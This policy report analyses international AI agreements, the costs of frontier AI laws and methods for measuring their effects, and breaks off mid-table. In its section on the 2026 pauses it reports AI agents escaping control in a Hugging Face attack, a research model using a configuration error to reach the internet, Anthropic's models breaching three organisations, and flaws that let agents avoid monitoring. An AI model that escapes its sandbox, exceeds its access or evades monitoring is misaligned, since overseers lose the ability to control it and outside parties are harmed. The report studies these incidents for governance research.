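The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the UK and the US signed it, but signing alone does not bind them to its duties. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council members. States that ratify it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess its risks and give people a way to complain.

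The treaty changes little for frontier developers. It sets no thresholds and requires no tests or model reports, and each state can either apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". States may exempt national security activities. The treaty also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. It might therefore cover a test like the one that ended at Hugging Face.

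The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire through which companies can report how they follow the code. The questions cover seven subjects, including how a company identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents.

Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several Japanese technology companies and a South Korean preparatory school. Of the five American developers whose chief executives signed the White House Accord in 2026, only Meta and xAI did not answer. The OECD's analysis found that testing methods varied widely and that mostly larger companies used tools for marking AI-generated content. Companies write the answers in their own words and nobody audits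 them, so the number of participants is more reliable than any count of their practices.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement that excluded either country would leave out many of the models that matter. The two governments agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks.

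On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China published nearly the same text a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The main difference is that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share.

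The consultant Paul Triolo, interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The US has no federal rule requiring such reports, and California decided that the Hugging Face attack fell outside its own law.

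Setting the threshold will also be difficult. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim of the Hugging Face attack had been Chinese, the attack would have led to a call to Beijing under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

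Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported that the two countries had set the next round of talks for 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is the closest the two countries have come to mutual restraint on AI in 2026, but it rests on one official's account. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for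 continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), mentions only keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither understanding restricts how a company trains or releases a model.

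Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

### Canada's board and Europe's pact

On 22 September, the leaders of about 20 countries issued a joint statement at the UN calling for compulsory testing of frontier models. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) counts 20 countries, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 and the European Commission. The leaders also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. Trump told the General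 Assembly the same day that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Canada's Prime Minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor the global financial system and make recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That would go well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which leaves bank inspections to national regulators and can't force its members to do anything. Governments could easily join a board that only made recommendations and then ignore it. To test models, the board would need access that developers now give voluntarily to a few government institutes.

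On 3 December Solomon said that Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly", but he did not confirm that there would be a board (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

The EU wants a global agreement on AI and sees Trump's losses in the midterm elections as an opportunity. It is pursuing the agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter from three non-profits, which backs Canada's board and asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing and test results. On 1 December, ministers from countries including Hungary and France argued that Europe should take a leading role, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary has proposed placing outside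 evaluators inside the companies. EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*).

The midterms help the EU less than its officials seem to hope, because the president still negotiates for the United States and a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, more than the Democrats have. Congress could pass domestic rules that match Europe's, but they would face the same presidential veto as any other AI bill.

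### Why a state might agree or refuse

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between speed and restraint, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's value first and B's second.

| | B chooses restraint | B chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A chooses speed** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back as well. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

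Verification changes the sum. Let d be the chance that B catches A cheating early enough to speed up too, so that both end up with 1. The value to A of secretly breaking the agreement is then

d × 1 + (1 − d) × 4 = 4 − 3d

Cheating is worth less than 3, the value of keeping the agreement, whenever d, the chance of being caught, is more than one third. If that chance is 80%, cheating is worth only 1.6. The checks can therefore be far from perfect, but they must work quickly, because d is effectively zero if B learns of the breach only after A has finished training.

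Even good verification isn't enough to get states to sign. At d = 0.8, a state that holds back while the other races gets 0.8 on average, which is less than the 1 it gets by racing, so each state should hold back only if it expects the other to. Talks and small early agreements can help create that expectation.

The values also depend on what each government believes. One that fears losing control of its own models might value racing ahead alone at 2 instead of 4, and would then prefer restraint if it trusted the other side to hold back too. One confident of winning might value an open race at 3.5 and refuse any deal, however good the checks. The Trump administration sounds closer to the second kind. Bessent has said that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. McGuire observes that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason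 to keep racing too.

A government can also want talks for reasons not listed in this table. Former US officials told Chow that a dialogue would reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities to Washington. Chinese officials presumably realize this and may disclose less as a result.

### What a rival would have to check

| Promise | What the other state could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
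| No training run above an agreed size | Chips, data centres and their use | Undeclared chips, and better methods that need less computing |
| A minimum share of computing for safety research | Records of how a company uses its chips | Capability research labelled as safety research |
| Tests before release | The test results, or the model itself | Abilities that the model hides, and unreleased models |
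| Reports of serious incidents | Logs, and complaints from victims | Incidents with no outside victim |
| A human in military decisions | Very little from outside | A change of software after an inspection |

Limits on training are the most promising because frontier training needs many chips, which are physical objects. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud companies can distinguish training a model from running one. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, partly because good safety research can also make a model more capable.

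Inspectors would first have to find the chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from data centres rented abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). If so, a count of declared chips inside China would miss almost two-fifths of the total, and an agreement would need records from the countries that host the data centres as well as from the US and China. The forecast predates the November restrictions, which could reduce both renting and smuggling.

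Arms control treaties suggest what governments could agree on AI. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the US and Russia could each make up to 18 on-site inspections a year to check the other's nuclear forces. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. AI shares features with both nuclear and biological weapons. Data centres are large and visible, like missile silos, but someone can copy a finished model onto a few drives and run it elsewhere. Inspectors who could examine the model itself might also steal it, so each government would have to accept some of the risk of theft that developers already fear from auditors.

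### Whether agreements have changed what developers do

The best evidence on the effects of these agreements comes from the safety frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so it can't have caused those. Several others, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published their first within weeks of the February 2025 deadline, and the summit probably explains at least the timing. But companies made these promises, although at a meeting of governments, and the observed change was in the documents they published.

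The G7 questionnaire has led some companies to describe their practices in a common format, but the answers don't show whether any company adopted a practice in order to report it. The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic made after government tests are clearer changes in conduct, but they came from each company's own agreements with the institutes, not from the international network.

None of these agreements is known to have made a developer delay a model, restrict it or test it for longer. This is unsurprising, since most contain no requests or requirements for developers. Any effect would have to come through national law, as it might if the US made incident reporting compulsory so that its channel with China would work.

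## Costs, avoidance and unintended effects

Agreements between governments require little of developers, so nearly all the cost of frontier regulation comes from national and state law. Opponents of these laws often quote cost figures, but the best-known ones are for regulating other kinds of AI.

### What compliance costs

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the EU AI Act, cites estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add as much as 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) describes the 17% as a share of a system's total cost. This is slightly different, since an extra €17 on every €100 is 14.5% of the new total. The percentage comes from a 2021 estimate by Moritz Laurer and colleagues at the think tank CEPS. They meant it as an upper limit for "high-risk" systems, such as software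 that ranks job applicants, and assumed that the company had met none of the requirements beforehand.

Most of the €400,000 is likewise the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch, which a maker of medical devices, for example, would already have. Both figures also date from before the draft Act contained any duties for general-purpose models, so they can't include the cost of a safety framework or a report to the AI Office.

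A smaller firm's costs depend mostly on whether it builds a high-risk system or only uses one. *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB* (Wondrasek, 2026), a software company's blog post, traces another popular figure, €319,000, to an industry statement that cited the Commission's impact assessment. This figure is the initial cost for a company that builds a high-risk system and puts it on the market, which most small software firms don't do. Researchers also disagree about what to measure the cost against. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Act help or hindrance SMEs* describes a study with four scenarios, including one that started from the value of the AI market, one from research spending and one from the cost of developing software.

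Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, had language models read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. He reported the results in *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic*. He had tested the method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, where he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers facing new Californian privacy rules and a proposed federal reporting rule. He concluded there that official estimates were far too low. In the RAISE article he described the earlier results more cautiously, writing that the models often came close to the official figures but expected higher ongoing costs.

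A language model's guess at costs can't show that an official guess is wrong, because that would take records of what companies spent. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates costs of $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years, but its figures have the same weakness and concern a bill on automated decisions rather than frontier models.

Even so, the cost is probably small next to what frontier developers spend on their models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model with 10^26 operations costs around $100 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, which is about 1% of that. Suppose Marram, the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in turnover, also employed 30 compliance staff at $400,000 each. They would cost $12 million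 a year, or 0.06% of turnover. A rival with $600 million in turnover that needed the same staff would pay 2%. Fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies, which is a good argument for the revenue thresholds in the state laws.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to wait. Waiting could cost Marram much more than paperwork: if each month of delay lost it $50 million, one month would cost four times as much as a year of compliance staff. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. The law therefore adds less than the total cost of complying with it.

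### Late releases in Europe

Several companies have launched AI products late in the EU or withheld them. These cases repeatedly involve two older laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology platforms treat competitors.

| Product | What happened | Reason given | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks in April 2023 | Italy's privacy regulator objected to its use of personal data | GDPR |
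| Google's Bard | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after the US | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information | GDPR |
| Meta AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, about 18 months after the US | Ireland's regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts | GDPR |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta withheld them from EU-based companies and developers from September 2024 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment | None named; press reports pointed to the GDPR |
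| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Duties to make products work with competitors' products | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, under three months after the US | No specific reason | None named |

All six cases began before 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started to apply. A company might still hold a product back because it expects a law, and that may be part of what Meta meant by "unpredictable". But OpenAI also kept Sora out of the UK and Switzerland, where the AI Act doesn't apply.

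Releases after the AI Act's duties began on 2 August 2025 are better evidence of its effects. OpenAI launched GPT-5 five days later, and Europeans got it in the same week as Americans. One launch proves little, especially since the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. In June 2026 an American directive, not the AI Act, caused Europeans to lose access to two frontier models, Fable and Mythos.

A list of delays also exaggerates the problem, because products that arrive on time don't make the news. A fair comparison would count every major release in the United States and Europe, and separate new models from features such as phone assistants, which raise more questions about personal data and competition.

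### Investment and new companies

Privacy law has a longer record than AI law. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones.

That result could also apply to small firms that build high-risk systems under the AI Act. Many apps earn so little that a modest new cost can make them not worth keeping, and a cost of €300,000 could have the same effect on a start-up's hiring software. The result applies poorly to frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and a company that can pay $100 million for a training run is unlikely to give up over a few million dollars in compliance costs.

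Frontier AI laws might still affect start-ups through their investors. According to Brookings, some venture capitalists worry that even indirect expectations will raise costs for the companies they fund, while others see mature governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. Brookings gives no figures for how either group invests.

Share prices would be a poor guide to the cost of SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the governor signed it, and the listed developers are very large. An ordinary 1% move in the shares of a $2 trillion company changes its value by $20 billion, which would hide a compliance cost of $12 million.

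### How companies might avoid the rules

*Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the term "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, for obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. High costs give companies a reason to get around as much of the AI Act as they can, while heavy fines give them a reason to stay within its wording. The paper quotes fines of up to 7% of turnover, but those are for banned uses of AI. Providers of frontier models face at most 3%, so they have less reason to follow even the wording.

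A company can make its promises vaguer once they become legally binding. Anthropic's thin compliance framework is the best evidence of this. Its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy is weaker evidence, because Anthropic attributed the change to competition. A company might also drop a promise because it has become harder to keep as its models improve, and outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from a response to regulation.

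Developers may also respond by cutting back on voluntary disclosure. In a comparable case from American securities law, companies that published forecasts risked shareholder lawsuits if the forecasts turned out wrong, and Congress gave them more protection in 1995. The accounting researchers Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that high-technology companies then published sales and earnings forecasts more often, which suggests that the fear of lawsuits had deterred some of them.

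SB 53's good-faith exception may provide similar protection, but California still uses OpenAI's own count of its losses of control in its lawsuit. Legal pressure can also coincide with more disclosure, as when OpenAI promised in September to disclose more incidents.

Companies can also move work outside the law's scope. Critics cited by Brookings fear that developers will stay just below the compute threshold or organise themselves to keep revenue under $500 million. Splitting up a company wouldn't get it under SB 53's revenue threshold, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates. A company could more easily delay publishing a model report by using its best model privately for longer, though SB 53's duties on internal use would still apply.

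The AI Alliance, an industry group, warned in its campaign against the RAISE Act that companies might have to move research out of New York. Moving wouldn't help much under the final law, because to escape it a developer would have to give up its New York customers as well as its New York offices. Similarly, a company that moved a laboratory from Paris to San Francisco would still have duties under the AI Act if it sold its models in the EU.

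### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

A rule can backfire even if every company obeys it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how with a mathematical model of two companies. A creator builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of an application that writes clinical notes. The companies move in order:

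1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialist or both.
2. The creator chooses how much to invest in performance and in safety, or drops out.
3. The specialist sees the result and adds to either, or drops out.
4. The companies sell the product and share the revenue.

Customers pay more for a better and safer product. Each additional unit of safety costs more than the last, because costs rise with the square of the investment.

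An early version of the paper includes a simpler game with safety alone. Let *c* be the level of safety that the creator reaches and *s* the level of the finished product. If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

Creator: ½*s* − *c*²

Specialist: ½*s* − (*s* − *c*)²

Without a rule, the creator stops at 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, because going further would cost each of them more than it brings in. The table compares this result with three possible rules.

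| Rule | Creator's safety | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Creator must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the rule covers only the specialist, the creator can save money by no longer investing in safety and leaving all the work to the specialist. It knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 before selling it and will still make a tiny profit. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been with no rule. In this example, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than having no rule. Below that range, the creator earns more by investing as before. Above it, the specialist has to make the product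 safer than it would have been without a rule.

When the rule covers both companies, the product is twice as safe and both earn more. An informal agreement couldn't achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would gain by cutting its share of the safety investment once the creator had paid for its own. The creator would expect that and cut its share too. The rule makes both promises credible. It raises their combined profit by 0.125, so together they would be willing to pay up to that amount for it.

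The backfiring result also holds in the full game with performance, provided that both companies would invest in both qualities without a rule. It also appeared in simulations where the companies negotiated how to split revenue. A rule on the creator alone never backfires in the model.

These results assume that the specialist can supply the safety that the creator leaves out and can't make the model less safe, although fine-tuning sometimes does. They also assume that safety is a single number that customers pay for, that the creator and specialist have no competitors, and that both always either comply or drop out.

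The first assumption fits the clinical notes application fairly well, since its developer can test for medical errors. It fits catastrophic risks badly, because a hospital software company can't do much to stop someone else from using the underlying model to design a pathogen. The market may also pay the creator little for preventing harm to strangers, and if the creator would have invested nothing in safety anyway, it has no safety investment to cut. Laufer and colleagues therefore offer a better argument against weak rules on users of AI than against frontier laws, which mainly cover creators. Relying too heavily on rules on uses can also burden companies throughout the economy, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

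### The case that rules save money

Supporters of regulation apply similar logic to competing developers. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores argues that a careful company loses business to rivals that skip safety steps and release sooner. He says a minimum standard would remove that disadvantage, and he cites New York's cybersecurity rules as a precedent. The argument is plausible, but the standard must be strict enough to change what the careless company does. SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds, so it gives a careful developer little protection against a rival with a lax framework.

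Rules may also save customers money. Suppose 100 banks want to use a developer's model and each would spend $50,000 on the same basic safety tests. If the developer ran the tests once for $500,000 and published results that the banks could trust, the total cost would fall from $5 million to $500,000. While negotiators were finishing the AI Act, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reported concerns that, if general-purpose models were exempt, businesses building on them might lack adequate guarantees of how they would behave, which could hold back new products.

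Whether a report saves the banks anything depends on what it contains. A model report under SB 53 deals largely with catastrophic risks, so a bank can learn almost nothing from it about errors in loan decisions. The technical documents that the AI Act requires developers to give businesses are more likely to help.

A rule must also be clear to save anyone money. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups, and found significant practical hurdles even before the AI Act's first provisions had taken full effect. It proposed ways to make the law simpler and more certain without weakening its protections. The study is too small to show how much uncertainty costs, but it suggests that some of the burden comes from not knowing what the law requires, which a regulator could reduce without lowering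 any safety standard.

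## How the effect of these laws could be measured

To find out what a law has changed, researchers usually compare the people or companies it covers with similar ones it doesn't cover, before and after it takes effect. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) applies this method to American state laws on AI-generated campaign material, comparing a state's candidates before and after its law took effect with candidates elsewhere in the same election year. The comparison works because there are many candidates, and one in Ohio has little reason to follow a Texas law. The method is harder to apply to frontier developers, because there are few of them and nearly all the large American ones fall under the same laws.

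### Why the usual comparison struggles

In its simplest form, the estimate is one change minus another:

Effect = change at covered companies − change at uncovered companies

Suppose covered developers lengthen their tests from an average of 20 days to 30 after SB 53 takes effect, while uncovered developers lengthen theirs from 10 days to 14. The estimated effect of the law is 10 − 4 = 6 days. This estimate is correct only if covered developers would also have added four days without the law.

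There are good reasons to doubt this. The covered developers are the largest and have the most capable models, so they might have added more testing than the others even without the law. Uncovered developers may also react to the law. If they added their four days because they expected to cross the threshold soon, the law's effect on the covered developers was ten days, and the comparison understates it.

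Researchers cannot easily measure a law's effect by comparing countries with and without it. A developer usually tests a model once and releases it in many countries, so there is no second version unaffected by the law to compare it with.

Early compliance also hides effects. If Marram, the hypothetical developer, had doubled its testing in October 2025, just after California's governor signed SB 53, a comparison of December with January would show no change. A researcher could use the previous summer as the starting point, but the comparison would then include the effects of everything else that happened in the autumn. Since catastrophes are too rare to count, all these comparisons have to use what companies do as a stand-in for safety.

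### What the start dates can show

The laws start at different times, which gives researchers several separate chances to look for a change.

| Start | What changes | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it | Developers below the compute or revenue threshold | They are smaller and mostly have weaker models |
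| EU fines, August 2026 | The Commission can punish breaches of duties that already applied | The same developers a year earlier | The Hugging Face attack happened a few weeks before |
| RAISE Act, January 2027 | Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, against 15 days in California | The same developers' earlier reports to California | There are few incidents, and the reports are confidential |
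| SB 315 audits, January 2028 | An outside auditor checks each large developer | The same developers in 2027 | Companies have had since July 2026 to prepare |

A before-and-after comparison is most convincing when the change matches a detail of the law. If developers' incident reports usually arrived on the tenth day in 2026 and on the third day in 2027, New York's 72-hour limit would explain the change much better than pressure from customers. Similarly, if a company that had published no model reports began to publish them in January 2026, with exactly the items that SB 53 lists, the law would be the most likely reason. More careful testing is harder to attribute to the law, because SB 53 doesn't set a number of days or a standard for testing that researchers could look for.

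*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares how companies disclosed changes to their safety frameworks before and after SB 53 took effect. Zhu checked whether each company's own changelog or announcement identified the important changes between successive versions. Companies failed to identify 60% of these changes in three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in five revisions afterwards. This might suggest that SB 53, which requires companies to publish their reasons for a material change, did not make them more open about changes.

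But the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and Anthropic's share of unidentified changes rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. A company can also give its reasons for a revision, as SB 53 requires, without listing every change. Zhu draws no causal conclusion. Under a looser standard that counts a vague mention as disclosure, the overall share of unidentified changes falls from 64% to 30%. Language models did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently.

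### Eight developers and 56 arrangements

Even a perfect comparison would run into the small number of companies. Take eight developers, five covered and three uncovered, and record how many days of testing each one added after the law began. The number of ways to pick the three uncovered developers is

8! ÷ (5! × 3!) = 56

A permutation test assumes that the law had no effect, so the labels "covered" and "uncovered" are arbitrary. The researcher tries all 56 arrangements of the labels and counts how many give a gap at least as large as the observed one. That count divided by 56 is the p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the law had no effect.

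The best possible result is that every covered developer added more testing than every uncovered one. Only one arrangement does this, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/56, or about 0.018. One awkward company is enough to weaken the result, as in these invented figures:

| | Days of testing added |
|---|---|
| Five covered developers | 9, 8, 7, 6, 3 |
| Three uncovered developers | 4, 2, 1 |

The covered developers added 6.6 days on average and the others 2.3. But one uncovered developer added more days than one covered developer, so two arrangements give a gap at least this big, and the p-value doubles to 0.036. A third such arrangement would raise it to 0.054, above the commonly used 5% limit. The test could therefore miss a substantial effect of a law.

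These figures are for a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. Testing for a decrease as well would double them here. Testing several outcomes also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. A common correction divides the 5% limit by the number of outcomes. With three outcomes the limit becomes 1.67%, which is below 1/56, so no result could pass.

Zhu faced the same limit in comparing eight framework revisions, three that companies had explained in prose and five with an itemised list. Companies failed to identify 70% of changes in the first group and 61% in the second. The p-value was 0.13, because seven of the 56 possible ways to split the revisions into groups of three and five gave a difference at least as extreme. Zhu did not treat the 392 changes in those revisions as independent cases, because the changes a company makes in one revision have a common cause. The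 same caution applies to enlarging a study by counting models instead of developers.

A very small p-value would still not prove that the law worked, since the larger, covered developers might have added more testing anyway.

Selecting models at random within companies would avoid that problem. Suppose six developers each release eight models a year, and a regulator picks half of the 48 at random. It tells the developer a month before each selected release that an outside team will repeat its tests. If developers then test the selected models longer than the others, the prospect of a check is the reason. This would measure the effect of checking rather than of a whole law, and developers might raise their standards for every model, which would hide some of the effect. But it would provide far better evidence than comparing eight companies.

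### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly stopped some of its own work, which is the kind of change in conduct that a frontier law might aim to produce.

- *After the July attack on Hugging Face:* OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also stopped some training of models meant for release for two weeks.
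- *7 August:* The company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- *18 August:* It announced the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- *28 August:* OpenAI restarted that run.
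- *September:* A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.
- *1 October:* Training resumed, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. On 31 August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

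OpenAI said it took the August measures because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Several other explanations are possible.

| Explanation | What supports it | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The incidents | The July and September pauses each followed one | What the company did after earlier escapes that stayed private |
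| Existing law | SB 53 had made the framework binding, and the Commission could impose fines from 2 August | Legal advice from before each pause |
| Customers | Businesses may not want to buy from a company that loses control of its agents | Complaints and cancelled contracts |
| Staff | Researchers may object to unsafe work or threaten to leave | Internal messages and resignations |
| Expected regulation | Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role | Briefings to the board and lobbying plans |

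The timing suggests that the incidents, rather than SB 53, led OpenAI to stop work in July. The law had been in force for more than six months by then, so it can't explain why OpenAI stopped in July rather than May. But it might explain part of how the company responded. For example, if OpenAI would have paused for one week without any frontier law but paused for two because of SB 53, then the incident caused the pause and the law added the second week.

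The September pause is harder to explain. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, although the escape seems to have been much smaller than the one in July. The company had apparently become quicker to stop, and several things could account for that. It had seen in July how badly an escape could end, and it had since written stricter security rules. By September the Commission could also fine it, and state attorneys general were demanding answers.

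Anthropic's pause does little to separate the effect of the laws from the effect of the incidents, because Anthropic had also had incidents and was subject to the same laws. Developers that were subject to those laws but had no incident would be a more useful comparison. Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed no incidents by late July. If they trained as usual all summer, that would strengthen the case that the incidents were the main reason for the pauses. But a developer can pause without announcing it, so outsiders don't know whether these two did.

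The pauses seem to have slowed OpenAI's research. The company said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". At the August briefing, its chief scientist also spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to keep advancing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company is unlikely to accept such delays only for publicity.

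It is unclear whether the work is now safer. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

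### What people inside companies say

People who work in AI companies can describe how a law affects decisions that outsiders never see. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of such people, whose work includes testing models for bias, protecting privacy and documenting how a system works. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work lower priority than building and releasing products.

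Several studies found that regulation helps these employees win staff, time and money. An employee has a stronger case for a bias test when it is a condition of selling in Europe than when the only argument for it is ethical. The legal argument works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. It can also work before a law is in force, since managers often prepare for rules they expect.

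This is good evidence of a mechanism, meaning a way a law can change what a company does, but it doesn't show how large the change is. Suppose Marram's head of safety asks for ten more testers, cites SB 53 and gets two. Marram might have hired them anyway or moved them from another safety team. In either case the law would not have increased the number of safety staff, though she may sincerely believe it got her both testers. To measure the effect, a researcher would need staffing figures from several companies over several years, including companies where the same argument failed.

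The studies are poorly suited to measuring the effect of these laws. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two used controlled experiments. Most concern older kinds of AI, such as software that scores loan applications. Deng and colleagues list frontier developers among the places researchers still need to study.

However, companies in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the skills to do it. Deng and colleagues call the general problem "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that leave its products unchanged.

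### Who holds the data

Researchers could learn much more from a few plain figures that developers already have or could easily record.

| Measure | Who has it | What frontier laws make public |
|---|---|---|
| Days spent testing each model | The developer | No figure; model reports only have to summarise the assessments |
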